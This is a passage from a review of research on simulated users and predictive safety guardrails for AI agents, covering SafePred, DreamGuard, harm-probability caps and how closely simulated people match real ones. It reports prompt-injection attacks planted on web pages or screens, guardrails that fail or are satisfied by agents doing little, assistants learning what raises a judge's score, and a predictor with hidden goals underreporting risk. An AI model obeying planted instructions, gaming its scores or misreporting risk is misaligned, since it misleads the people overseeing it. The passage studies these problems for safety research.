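Training with the role-playing user thus produced no detectable benefit for real people, although it raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored 72.9 when it talked to the fine-tuned simulator, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. Suh and colleagues attribute this to real users being less cooperative and less predictable than role-playing models.

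They suggest testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators as a cheaper substitute for testing with people. Such a test would have revealed only part of the weakness of role-play training. With the fine-tuned simulator, the untrained assistant scored 60.9, so role-play training appeared to improve the assistant by 12 points, but people did not prefer the trained assistant. It may have learned both what works on its simulated user and what raises a judge model's score.

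The fine-tuned simulator helped most with open-ended work. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the one trained with simple role-play, but the two assistants did not differ significantly in maths or coding. People who preferred the first assistant's replies often called them personal and natural, while others found them too long.

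Replacing the role-playing model with a larger, newer one of 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate on WildBench only from 61.3% to 63.3%, which could be chance. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. A more capable model may write more fluently without behaving more like a user, unless it learns from real users' data.

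These results seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' study, in which training with a role-playing simulator produced an assistant that people liked better. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, a different simulator and rewards tied to specific tasks, any of which could explain the difference. Suh and colleagues also tested only the simplest role-play method with people, and more realistic versions of the method did better on WildBench. So training with role-play can improve an assistant, but the assistant's success with the simulated user is poor evidence that it has improved.

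### Repeated training in a simulated social world

In these studies, the training eventually ends, but *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026) proposes a repeating cycle. In the "wake" phase, an agent talks to simulated characters. In the "sleep" phase, the system turns records of those conversations into training examples and updates the agent. In the "deploy" phase, the updated agent returns to the simulated world.

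Each record contains the setting, what the agent could observe, its estimate of the characters' mental states, its action, and what it said. The system also generates alternative actions and estimates their results, so that training can compare them with the action the agent took. It trains actions and dialogue separately because an agent can choose a good plan and explain it badly, or speak politely while achieving nothing.

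Luo tested the method on eight kinds of scene, such as organising a team lunch or settling a dispute over a birthday budget. Each model played 45 episodes across three levels of difficulty. Training raised the share of goals a 7-billion-parameter model completed from 43.6% to 58.2%, and the number of episodes it passed from 17 to 29. Gemini 3 Flash completed the same share of goals and passed 27 episodes, a difference too small to show that the trained model was better.

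Luo also reports that the trained model forgot nothing as the scenes became harder. Its pass rate on the easiest scenes stayed at 83% through three rounds, but that was only five of six episodes each time. The untrained model passed zero, then two, then three of six on the same scenes without learning anything, so results from so few episodes can change a lot by chance. On the hardest scenes, both models passed a third of the episodes.

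Luo's system normally discards training examples whose scores it can't trace to a source. Without this filter, the trained model passed no episodes, which is worse than with no training. A standard reinforcement learning method without the rest of the system reduced the pass rate from 37.8% to 22.2%. Poor feedback from a simulated world can therefore damage abilities a model already had. Luo reports no test with people, so it is unknown whether the successful version would be any better at coordinating a real lunch.

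### Paying for each action or paying in advance

Simulating the effects of every action adds computation each time an agent acts. In Sun and colleagues' method, if each event leads to three others, a search five levels deep produces 363 events for one answer. They also trained a model on revised answers to 12,000 prompts so that it could give safer answers without searching. When GPT-4o judged the answers, this model still beat the comparison methods, though with more ties. Preparing the training data takes about as many projections as answering 12,000 requests with the search, so training saves computation only after about that many requests. A clinic that sends 50 messages a day would take about 240 days to reach that point, while a company that handles millions of requests would reach it almost at once.

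A simulation run before an agent sends a message can take into account that this patient has already had one appointment cancelled. Training on simulated patients loses such details, because the agent learns what worked on average. It also leaves no written forecast for a nurse to check.

Even a simulator based on real people can become less accurate during training. Suh and colleagues point out that as the assistant changes, it leads conversations into situations that the simulator's data doesn't cover. They suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and continuing for only a few turns. This leaves fewer turns for errors to build up, but the simulation may end before a clarifying question proves useful. Developers could instead keep updating the simulator with new conversations between the assistant and real users, though this brings back much of the expense that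 simulation was meant to avoid.

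## Blocking actions that are predicted to cause harm

Even a well-trained agent can propose a harmful action, so developers can add a guardrail that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

### Judging the present or the future

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes most guardrails for agents that operate a computer as reactive, meaning that they judge an action by what is visible when the agent proposes it. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for such agents, receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then either allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task. After a block, it gives the agent a short explanation, and the agent tries again from the same screen. If the agent uses up its attempts, the run ends and counts as a failure.

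A reactive check can miss harm that comes later. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent trying to get a software project running proposes to change the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The change looks harmless and solves the immediate problem, but other programs that depend on the old version stop working, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system. Similarly, a clinic's assistant might delete a cancelled appointment to tidy the calendar, and next month nobody would know that the clinic had cancelled on this patient before.

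A predictive guardrail judges a forecast of an action's effects instead of the current situation, as Winfield's consequence engine did. This difference is less sharp with language models, because a model that judges the current screen may consider later effects without being told to. A predictive guardrail makes the forecast a required step.

### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred checks each action as follows:

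1. **Safety policy.** Before the task starts, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. The system adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. **Prediction.** When the agent proposes an action, a language model acting as the world model receives the screen, the action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and its recent steps. It describes what would change on the screen, then how the action would affect the rest of the task, including whether anyone could undo it.
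3. **Risk score.** The world model lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and the system converts the list into a score.
4. **Decision.** If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the world model explains the risk and suggests a safer alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

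In one test, an agent was about to type the placeholder "password" into a prompt for an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the password could later appear in logs or shared code. After this warning, the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the real password.

Chen and colleagues use a written judgement about the future as the long-term prediction. They avoid simulating one screen after another because errors build up and an attacker could interfere at any stage. This keeps the check short, but a supervisor has no sequence of predicted events to compare with what happens later.

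The rule about serving the task also means that SafePred can flag an agent for giving up. In one case, an attacker had placed text on the screen instructing the agent to stop work. The agent was about to obey, but the world model gave stopping a risk score of 0.8, and its feedback directed the agent to continue. That was correct, but the same rule could penalize a clinic's assistant that sensibly sends nothing and asks a nurse to call. To prevent this, the designers would have to make handing over to a nurse part of the task.

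### What SafePred's tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. WASP contains attacks in which someone has planted instructions on a web page. OS-Harm includes similar attacks, as well as tasks in which the agent may cause harm through its own mistakes. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policy and the percentage it completed.

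| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred had the best score in every column, but these results provide little evidence that it can foresee distant harm. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks and 44 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. With no guardrail, the agent followed the policy on 41 of those 44 tasks (93.2%). HarmonyGuard did no better, while SafePred achieved 100%, a gain of three tasks. General safety instructions also achieved 100%, but the agent then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or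 cumulative harms.

In another test, several guardrails labelled individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps, compared with 2.5% for the best reactive model. Since SafePred was only slightly better at recognising unsafe steps, much of its advantage in the live tests may come from the guidance it gives after blocking an action.

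On OS-Harm, SafePred used 86% more tokens than the unguarded agent and took about three times as long. HarmonyGuard took about as long as SafePred, so the delay comes from checking actions with a large language model, whether or not the check includes a forecast.

### A faster check

SafePred's language model has to read the history and write a forecast at every step. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a small network that keeps a fixed-size running summary. It still uses a language model, but only to convert the instruction, the screen and the proposed action into lists of numbers. The network uses these to predict what its summary would be after the action.

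DreamGuard calculates two scores from the predicted summary. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and the other whether the run as a whole is heading towards harm. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that leaks an internal file through three steps that each look routine. It finds the file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it.

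To teach the network to recognise such a build-up, they label the steps before the first harmful one with a target score:

target = e^(−(k − 1) / 1.5)

Here k is the number of steps left before the harmful one. The target is 1 for the step just before the harmful one, about 0.51 two steps before it and about 0.26 three steps before it. All earlier steps have a target of 0.

DreamGuard blocks an action if the action's immediate score passes one threshold. It puts the action on hold if the combined evidence, including risk from earlier steps, passes a second threshold. To set the thresholds, Lin and colleagues took a set of safe runs, recorded the highest score in each, and chose a value that only a small share of those runs would exceed.

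DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, which makes it 424 times faster than SafePred in their tests. They compared how many harmful runs each system caught and how many safe runs it interrupted:

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: harmful runs caught | DreamGuard: safe runs interrupted | SafePred: harmful runs caught | SafePred: safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
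| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, probably because it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. The study's SafetyDrift percentages are also consistent with a test of only 27 harmful and 27 safe runs, which would mean DreamGuard missed one harmful run and raised one false alarm. With the same thresholds, it interrupted almost eight times as large a share of safe runs on AgentDojo. A threshold that seldom interrupts safe runs in one setting can therefore interrupt many in another. SafePred did much worse in this study than in its developers' own tests, but those tests used different benchmarks, and a competing team ran this comparison.

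Predicting the next state helped the system avoid interrupting safe runs. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead, the system caught almost as many harmful runs on ASSE-Security (76.1%) but interrupted 25.4% of the safe ones, compared with 9.8% when it used prediction. This is more direct evidence that prediction helps than a comparison between two guardrails that differ in many ways.

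DreamGuard was also tested live with GPT-5.1 as the agent, on 48 harmful and 52 harmless cases. It raised the agent's safety rate on the harmful cases from 18.75% to 72.92%, but lowered its success rate on the harmless cases from 94.23% to 90.38%, a loss of two cases. The best competing guardrail also had a 90.38% success rate on the harmless cases, but its safety rate was 66.67%, three cases fewer than DreamGuard's.

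DreamGuard can stop an action but cannot suggest a better one. The check is fast enough for a clinic to run on every message, but staff would not learn why the system had stopped one. The clinic would also need examples of conversations that had harmed patients, labelled with the step at which the harm began. Even for computer tasks, two human reviewers of ASSE-Security runs agreed on the exact step only 79.6% of the time.

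### Refusing above a probability of harm

SafePred's score measures how badly a predicted outcome would break the rules. It is not the probability that someone will get hurt. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a guardrail that caps this probability, like the 1% limit on severe distress in the earlier clinic example:

block a if P(H | a, x) > C

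Here *a* is the proposed action, *x* is what the system knows about the situation, *H* is a particular harm, and *C* is the cap.

The risk estimate would come from a system called Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues want it to explain and predict the world without pursuing its own goals, because a guardrail with goals could misreport the risk. Scientist AI would also consider several explanations of the evidence instead of relying on the most likely one.

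Suppose a clinic's assistant has a 95% chance of being right that a patient is waiting for a routine check-up, in which case a blunt cancellation has a 0.1% chance of causing severe distress. There is a 5% chance that she is waiting for a biopsy result, which would raise the risk to 30%. The overall probability is:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.016

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the message. An assistant that considered only the more likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1% and send the message.

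*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) had already tested rules of this kind in a simple simulation, where an agent repeatedly chose between actions that might kill it. One guardrail used the highest risk estimate from any explanation that was still plausible. With a loose setting, it overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated the risk of those with a 50% chance of causing harm, so it could still miss the most dangerous actions.

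A guardrail can also fail when its estimates are accurate. A "cheating" guardrail, which used the true probabilities, almost eliminated deaths when the limit was low enough, but the agent often died when the limit was 10%. A limit on each action lets risk add up over many actions. If an agent takes ten actions that each have an independent 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A clinic's assistant that sends a patient many messages would therefore also need a limit on the total risk.

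A fixed limit also ignores the risk of doing nothing. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of making a wasted trip if the assistant stays silent, and a 5% chance if it sends a message that she might not read in time. A 1% limit would block the message, although sending it is much better for her. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the two options instead. Their guardrail withholds an output if:

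log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > threshold

p₁ is the probability of harm if the system releases the output, and p₀ is the probability of harm if the system withholds it. Releasing the message about the cancelled appointment lowers the risk, so the system doesn't block it.

This rule is stricter when the initial risk is small. Suppose the threshold is 0.69, which allows an output to roughly double the odds of harm, but no more. A message that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% would score 1.10, so the guardrail would block it. One that raised the risk from 30% to 33% would score 0.14 and pass, although it would harm 3 more people in every 100, compared with 0.2 more for the blocked message. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed would also need to limit the increase in probability.

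Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is still dangerous with this guardrail in place. The proof concerns predictors that systematically underestimate harm, as a system with hidden goals might. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as when an assistant upsets a patient because it misjudged how she would take an apology.

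The 2026 paper sets requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero, a research organisation, is developing the system. In *The Scientist AI*, an undated overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that the work is under way and that they are testing each component at increasing scale.

### Advice compared with a veto

Most tests of predictive guardrails measure only the final outcome, so they cannot show whether the forecasts were right or whether the agent used them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined these steps separately. They began by comparing three settings:

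- **No prediction:** the agent acts without a separate forecast.
- **Advice:** the agent can ask a world model to assess an action, but it can skip this step or ignore the answer.
- **Veto:** the system checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it considers too risky. The agent must then propose another action, which the system also checks.

The experiments used two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital work such as filing reports and handling complaints, and IS-Bench consists of household tasks in a simulated home. Four models acted as agents, and each normally made its own predictions. In HarnessAudit, the safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent breaks rules about tools, files or sharing information. The completion score gives credit for partly finished tasks.

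| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

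The veto improved safety for all four agents, though GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra completed less of their work. Advice made two agents safer and two less safe. Some of these changes are too small to mean much, because Qwen3.5-27B's score without predictions varied from 76.81 to 78.79 between runs. But Qwen's drop with advice is probably real, because its safety score also fell, by 5.9 and 4.8 points, when Zhao and colleagues used Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to make the predictions.

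Advice from the world model could make an agent less safe by failing to flag a violation. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and used the world model to check it. The world model found no violation, so the agent filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. Agents requested advice in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the rate at which they corrected an unsafe action ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6-Terra to 20% for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

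The veto was less useful in the household tasks. The share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, but GLM-5.3-Flash's share fell from 28.3% to 21.2%, and the other two agents' shares fell slightly. These results also vary for reasons unrelated to the predictions. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in these tasks, yet its share was 22.0% in the advice setting and 27.5% without predictions.

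One household run shows how a veto can fail. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and told the agent to switch off the strip, but the strip had no working switch in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model identified the strip as still live but scored the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The guardrail allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

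On average, the veto used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agent without prediction in the digital tasks and 3.15 times as many in the household tasks. Advice roughly doubled token use in the digital tasks.

### Whether the forecasts find the risks

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven models on recorded runs. Each model received the history and the next proposed action, and had to predict whether a particular step would break a safety rule. That step could be the proposed action or a later one, up to the sixth step in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks.

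They measured both recall, the share of risky steps that a model identifies, and accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right. The two can differ widely when most steps are safe. If 10 of 100 steps are risky and a model flags only two of those 10, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 92% but its recall is 20%. A guardrail that relied on this model would let the other eight risky steps through.

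Several models had this weakness, and their recall often fell sharply after the first step even when accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept its recall relatively steady when it judged later steps directly. Simulating the intermediate steps first did not reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B with full access to the rules, doing so improved accuracy at the sixth step but reduced recall.

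This is a demanding test because the model has to predict both the effects of the proposed action and what the agent will choose to do later. Suppose an assistant opens a patient's file and, three steps later, sends it to the wrong person. Opening the file did not make that mistake inevitable, so a model that failed to predict it may still understand the effects of opening a file. Low recall at later steps therefore shows that models are poor at forecasting how a run will continue, but not necessarily that they misjudge the consequences of an action. A guardrail that checks every action can also still block the mistake when the agent proposes to send the file. A later section covers the separate problem of errors that build up over many predicted steps.

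### When the forecast is corrupted

Finally, Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents used what the forecasts contained. They kept the veto but altered the feedback in five ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, replaced it with filler of similar length, or reversed the whole forecast. In a further test, they ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gave the agent feedback based on the real result. These are some of the scores for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks:

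| Feedback | Decision to allow or block | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | None | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal forecast | Original | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Unrelated text | Original | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Reversed forecast | Reversed | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Sandbox result | Based on the real result | 84.71 | 78.30 |

Qwen scored higher on safety with an irrelevant explanation than with the real one, but it completed less of its work. Part of a predictive guardrail's benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the forecast's content. An agent told only that its action was blocked has to look for the problem itself, and it may choose a more cautious action or give up on part of the task.

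But the forecasts may still have mattered, because in every version except the reversed one, the original forecast decided which actions to block and only the explanation changed. Researchers could test how much the choice of actions matters by blocking the same number of actions at random. If safety improved just as much, the forecast would add little beyond the interruption itself.

Reversing the forecasts blocked actions that the world model predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were risky. The agent's safety score still rose, probably because the agent could do so little, which a safety score can reward. With reversed forecasts, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.70 for completion.

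The results also differed between models. Removing the explanation, garbling it or replacing it with unrelated text lowered both safety and completion for Gemini-3.7-Flash, so this agent seems to have used the explanations' content. Its safety score was 72.20 with normal forecasts and 82.38 with sandbox results. Sandbox results made little difference to safety for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Better forecasts can help some agents a lot, while others may need to get better at using the forecasts they already receive.

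### From computer tasks to conversations

Applying these findings to harm in conversation is an inference, because the tests of SafePred, DreamGuard and the veto used computer or household tasks in which written rules or labels defined what was unsafe. Some of the digital tasks involved risks to people, such as revealing who had made a complaint, but the benchmark could check actions against rules about access and information. Such rules can miss harm in conversation, as when a clinic's assistant follows every rule about patient data but sends a message that frightens someone.

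The benefit of reconsidering might carry over to conversations. Hwang and colleagues' agents, for example, improved just by writing down mental states before they spoke. Tests of a predictive guardrail for conversations should therefore compare it with an instruction to reread the draft before sending it, to see whether the forecasts add any benefit.

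## How closely simulated people match real people

In many of the tests described so far, language models played the people. To measure fidelity, or how closely simulated behaviour matches real behaviour, researchers have to put the models and real people in the same situation and compare what they do.

### Average, spread and individual

A simulation can match a group's average response, the spread of responses within the group, or a particular person's response. In this invented example, a clinic sends five patients a blunt cancellation notice. The table shows how much distress each patient feels, from 0 to 10, and what two simulators predicted.

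| Patient | Real distress | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Carl | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dina | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Eva | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

Both simulators get the average exactly right. Simulator A predicts that everyone will be slightly upset, so the clinic would see no reason to treat anyone differently. Simulator B also gets the spread right, predicting that one patient in five will be very distressed. B is accurate enough for a decision about the whole group, such as rewording the notice. But if the clinic used B to decide whom to phone, a nurse would call Ben, who doesn't mind, and Eva would get the text.

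The average reaction can hide the fact that some patients react very badly and that Eva is one of them. To protect her, the clinic needs to know both, which requires accurate predictions of how much patients' reactions vary and of how Eva herself will react.

Simulator A's predictions are off by 2.4 points on average and B's by 3.6. A has the smaller error even though it doesn't distinguish between the patients, because a guess near the middle is seldom far wrong. This matters when researchers use average error to measure how well a model predicts individuals.

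### Real customers and simulated ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people. The study used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had three people play the customer in each of 165 tasks, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

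Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. The table compares the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with the scores that separate groups of participants got when compared with each other.

| What the score compares | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style, such as politeness and message length | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information the customer gives, and when | 86.6 | 97.9 |
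| Uncertainty and questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| How often the agent succeeds, on easy and hard tasks | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The first four scores come from counting features of the customers' messages. For each feature, the calculation is:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

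M is the simulator's figure and H is the human figure. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a match of 48.

Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant gave a name and postcode with no other words, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and thanked the agent. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. When the agent made mistakes, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach.

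In a study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. They say that simulators put the agent in "easy mode". A clinic that tested its assistant only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well it would work with real ones, especially those who give short answers or lose their temper.

Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than those from people who had talked to the agent. Its ratings were also higher for overall performance and willingness to use the agent again, and slightly lower only for whether the agent had completed the task. If an assistant chose its messages by predicted satisfaction, this bias could make poor messages look acceptable.

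More capable models were not reliably better simulators. OpenAI's GPT models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the small Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not help either. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

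The index has limits. The first four scores compare averages, so a simulator could score well even if its customers were all alike. The participants were also playing a role. Someone who has really lost a flight or a hospital appointment is probably angrier than someone pretending to, so the true gap in reactions is probably larger. Finally, Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play, which may have removed some of the awkward behaviour that simulators lack. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable.

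*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences in everyday planning. The study compared 2,124 conversations from 146 people who were planning trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill with 1,856 simulated ones. People usually worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups were similar in whether they explored one topic in depth or several in turn. But the people talked to assistants from several companies and the simulated users only to GPT models, so the assistants may account for some of the differences.

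### Behaviours that simulators miss or invent

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured the spread directly. They took a sample of 5,000 real chatbot conversations and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals in coding and writing tasks. A language model described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and gave feedback. Mehri and colleagues then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group:

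missed behaviour = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c))

invented behaviour = Σ Q(c) × log(Q(c) / P(c))

Here P(c) is the share of real users in group c, Q(c) is the share of simulated users in that group, and Σ sums over all groups. Suppose 20% of real patients answer in one word but only 1% of simulated patients do. Using natural logarithms, this group adds 0.60 to the first measure and subtracts 0.03 from the second. The first measure therefore rises sharply when a simulator leaves out something people often do, and the second when it does something people rarely do.

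A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, captures both kinds of error. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. These are some of the results:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
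| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

In coding, even the best simulators differed from real users about nine times as much as real users differed from each other, and in writing, about twenty times as much. They matched real users best in what they asked for and what background they gave, and worst in communication style and the kinds of conversational moves they made. Larger models were closer to real users in some model families, but in the Llama family the smaller model was closer.

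HumanLM-opinion and UserLM-8B, two small models trained to behave like people, did well here, though UserLM-8B had an unfair advantage because it was trained on conversations from the same collection. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen model was closer to real users before its developers trained it to be an assistant. Training a model to be helpful may make it worse at simulating people who aren't helpful.

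Combining two simulators with different tendencies produced a more realistic range of behaviour than using either alone. A clinic could therefore use several models to simulate its patients, although the simulation would still leave out any behaviour that none of the models produces.

The rankings also differ sharply between studies. HumanLM-opinion was among the best simulators of people who wanted help with code, but it came last of the 31 simulated customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked near the top in one study and well down the list in the other. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both results could be right. But a designer choosing a model to simulate patients can't rely on its scores as a simulated customer or programmer.

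### Reactions to a change in the situation

When an agent compares drafts, it relies on simulated people to react realistically to the differences. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ability in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They built 30 tests from 15 published studies of people, and 11 of these tests cover whether a change in the situation alters what people do. In one of the original experiments, for example, people disclosed more about themselves on a casual quiz page than on a formal survey page. The other tests cover attitudes, such as worry about data collection, and how those attitudes relate to each other.

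Li and colleagues scored the simulations from 0 to 100, and the averages for the 12 models ranged from 50 to 64. In the behaviour tests, a simulation in which the change has no effect scores 50. When the simulated people had only basic demographic descriptions, half of the behaviour scores were below about 52, so many of the simulations showed little effect or the opposite effect.

The score also doesn't depend on the size of the effect in the original study. If simulated people disclose 1.4 times as often on the casual page, the score is about 54, whether real people disclosed 1.4 times or three times as often. For a score above 95, simulated people must show the behaviour more than 60 times as often with one version as with the other. High scores in these tests therefore show that a simulation got the direction of the effect right, but it may have greatly exaggerated the size.

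Larger models again had no clear advantage. GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 61.0, while the full GPT-4.1 averaged 50.4. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason lowered its score slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be too rational to imitate the shortcuts people take with security.

More detailed descriptions of people could make the simulated population less varied. One question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents. When the descriptions covered general attitudes to privacy, 461 of 759 simulated people gave the highest answer, and many of the others mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When the descriptions focused on the habits that the questionnaire asked about, 754 did. Yet descriptions tailored to the situation helped slightly in the behaviour tests. A designer who described a patient as "anxious" would run the same risk, because the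 model might make her anxious about everything, including messages that would reassure her.

### Simulating one known person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for simulating individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They also completed surveys, economic games with real money and five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what each person said and answers new questions as that person.

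Park and colleagues tested the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. They measured accuracy as the share of questions on which the simulation picked the same answer as the person. Participants answered the questions again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
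| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics only | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations became much more accurate when given information from the person being simulated, while demographics hardly helped. The best simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer and the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. Its answers also matched the person's more often than they matched those of a simulation with no personal information, which was not true of the demographic simulation.

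An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is normalised, meaning the simulation's accuracy is divided by people's own consistency. The same calculation now gives 87% for interviews (69.4 / 79.5) and 92% for interviews and surveys combined. Always guessing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, scores 75%. A normalised score can therefore sound much more impressive than it is if readers don't know how well a simple guess would score.

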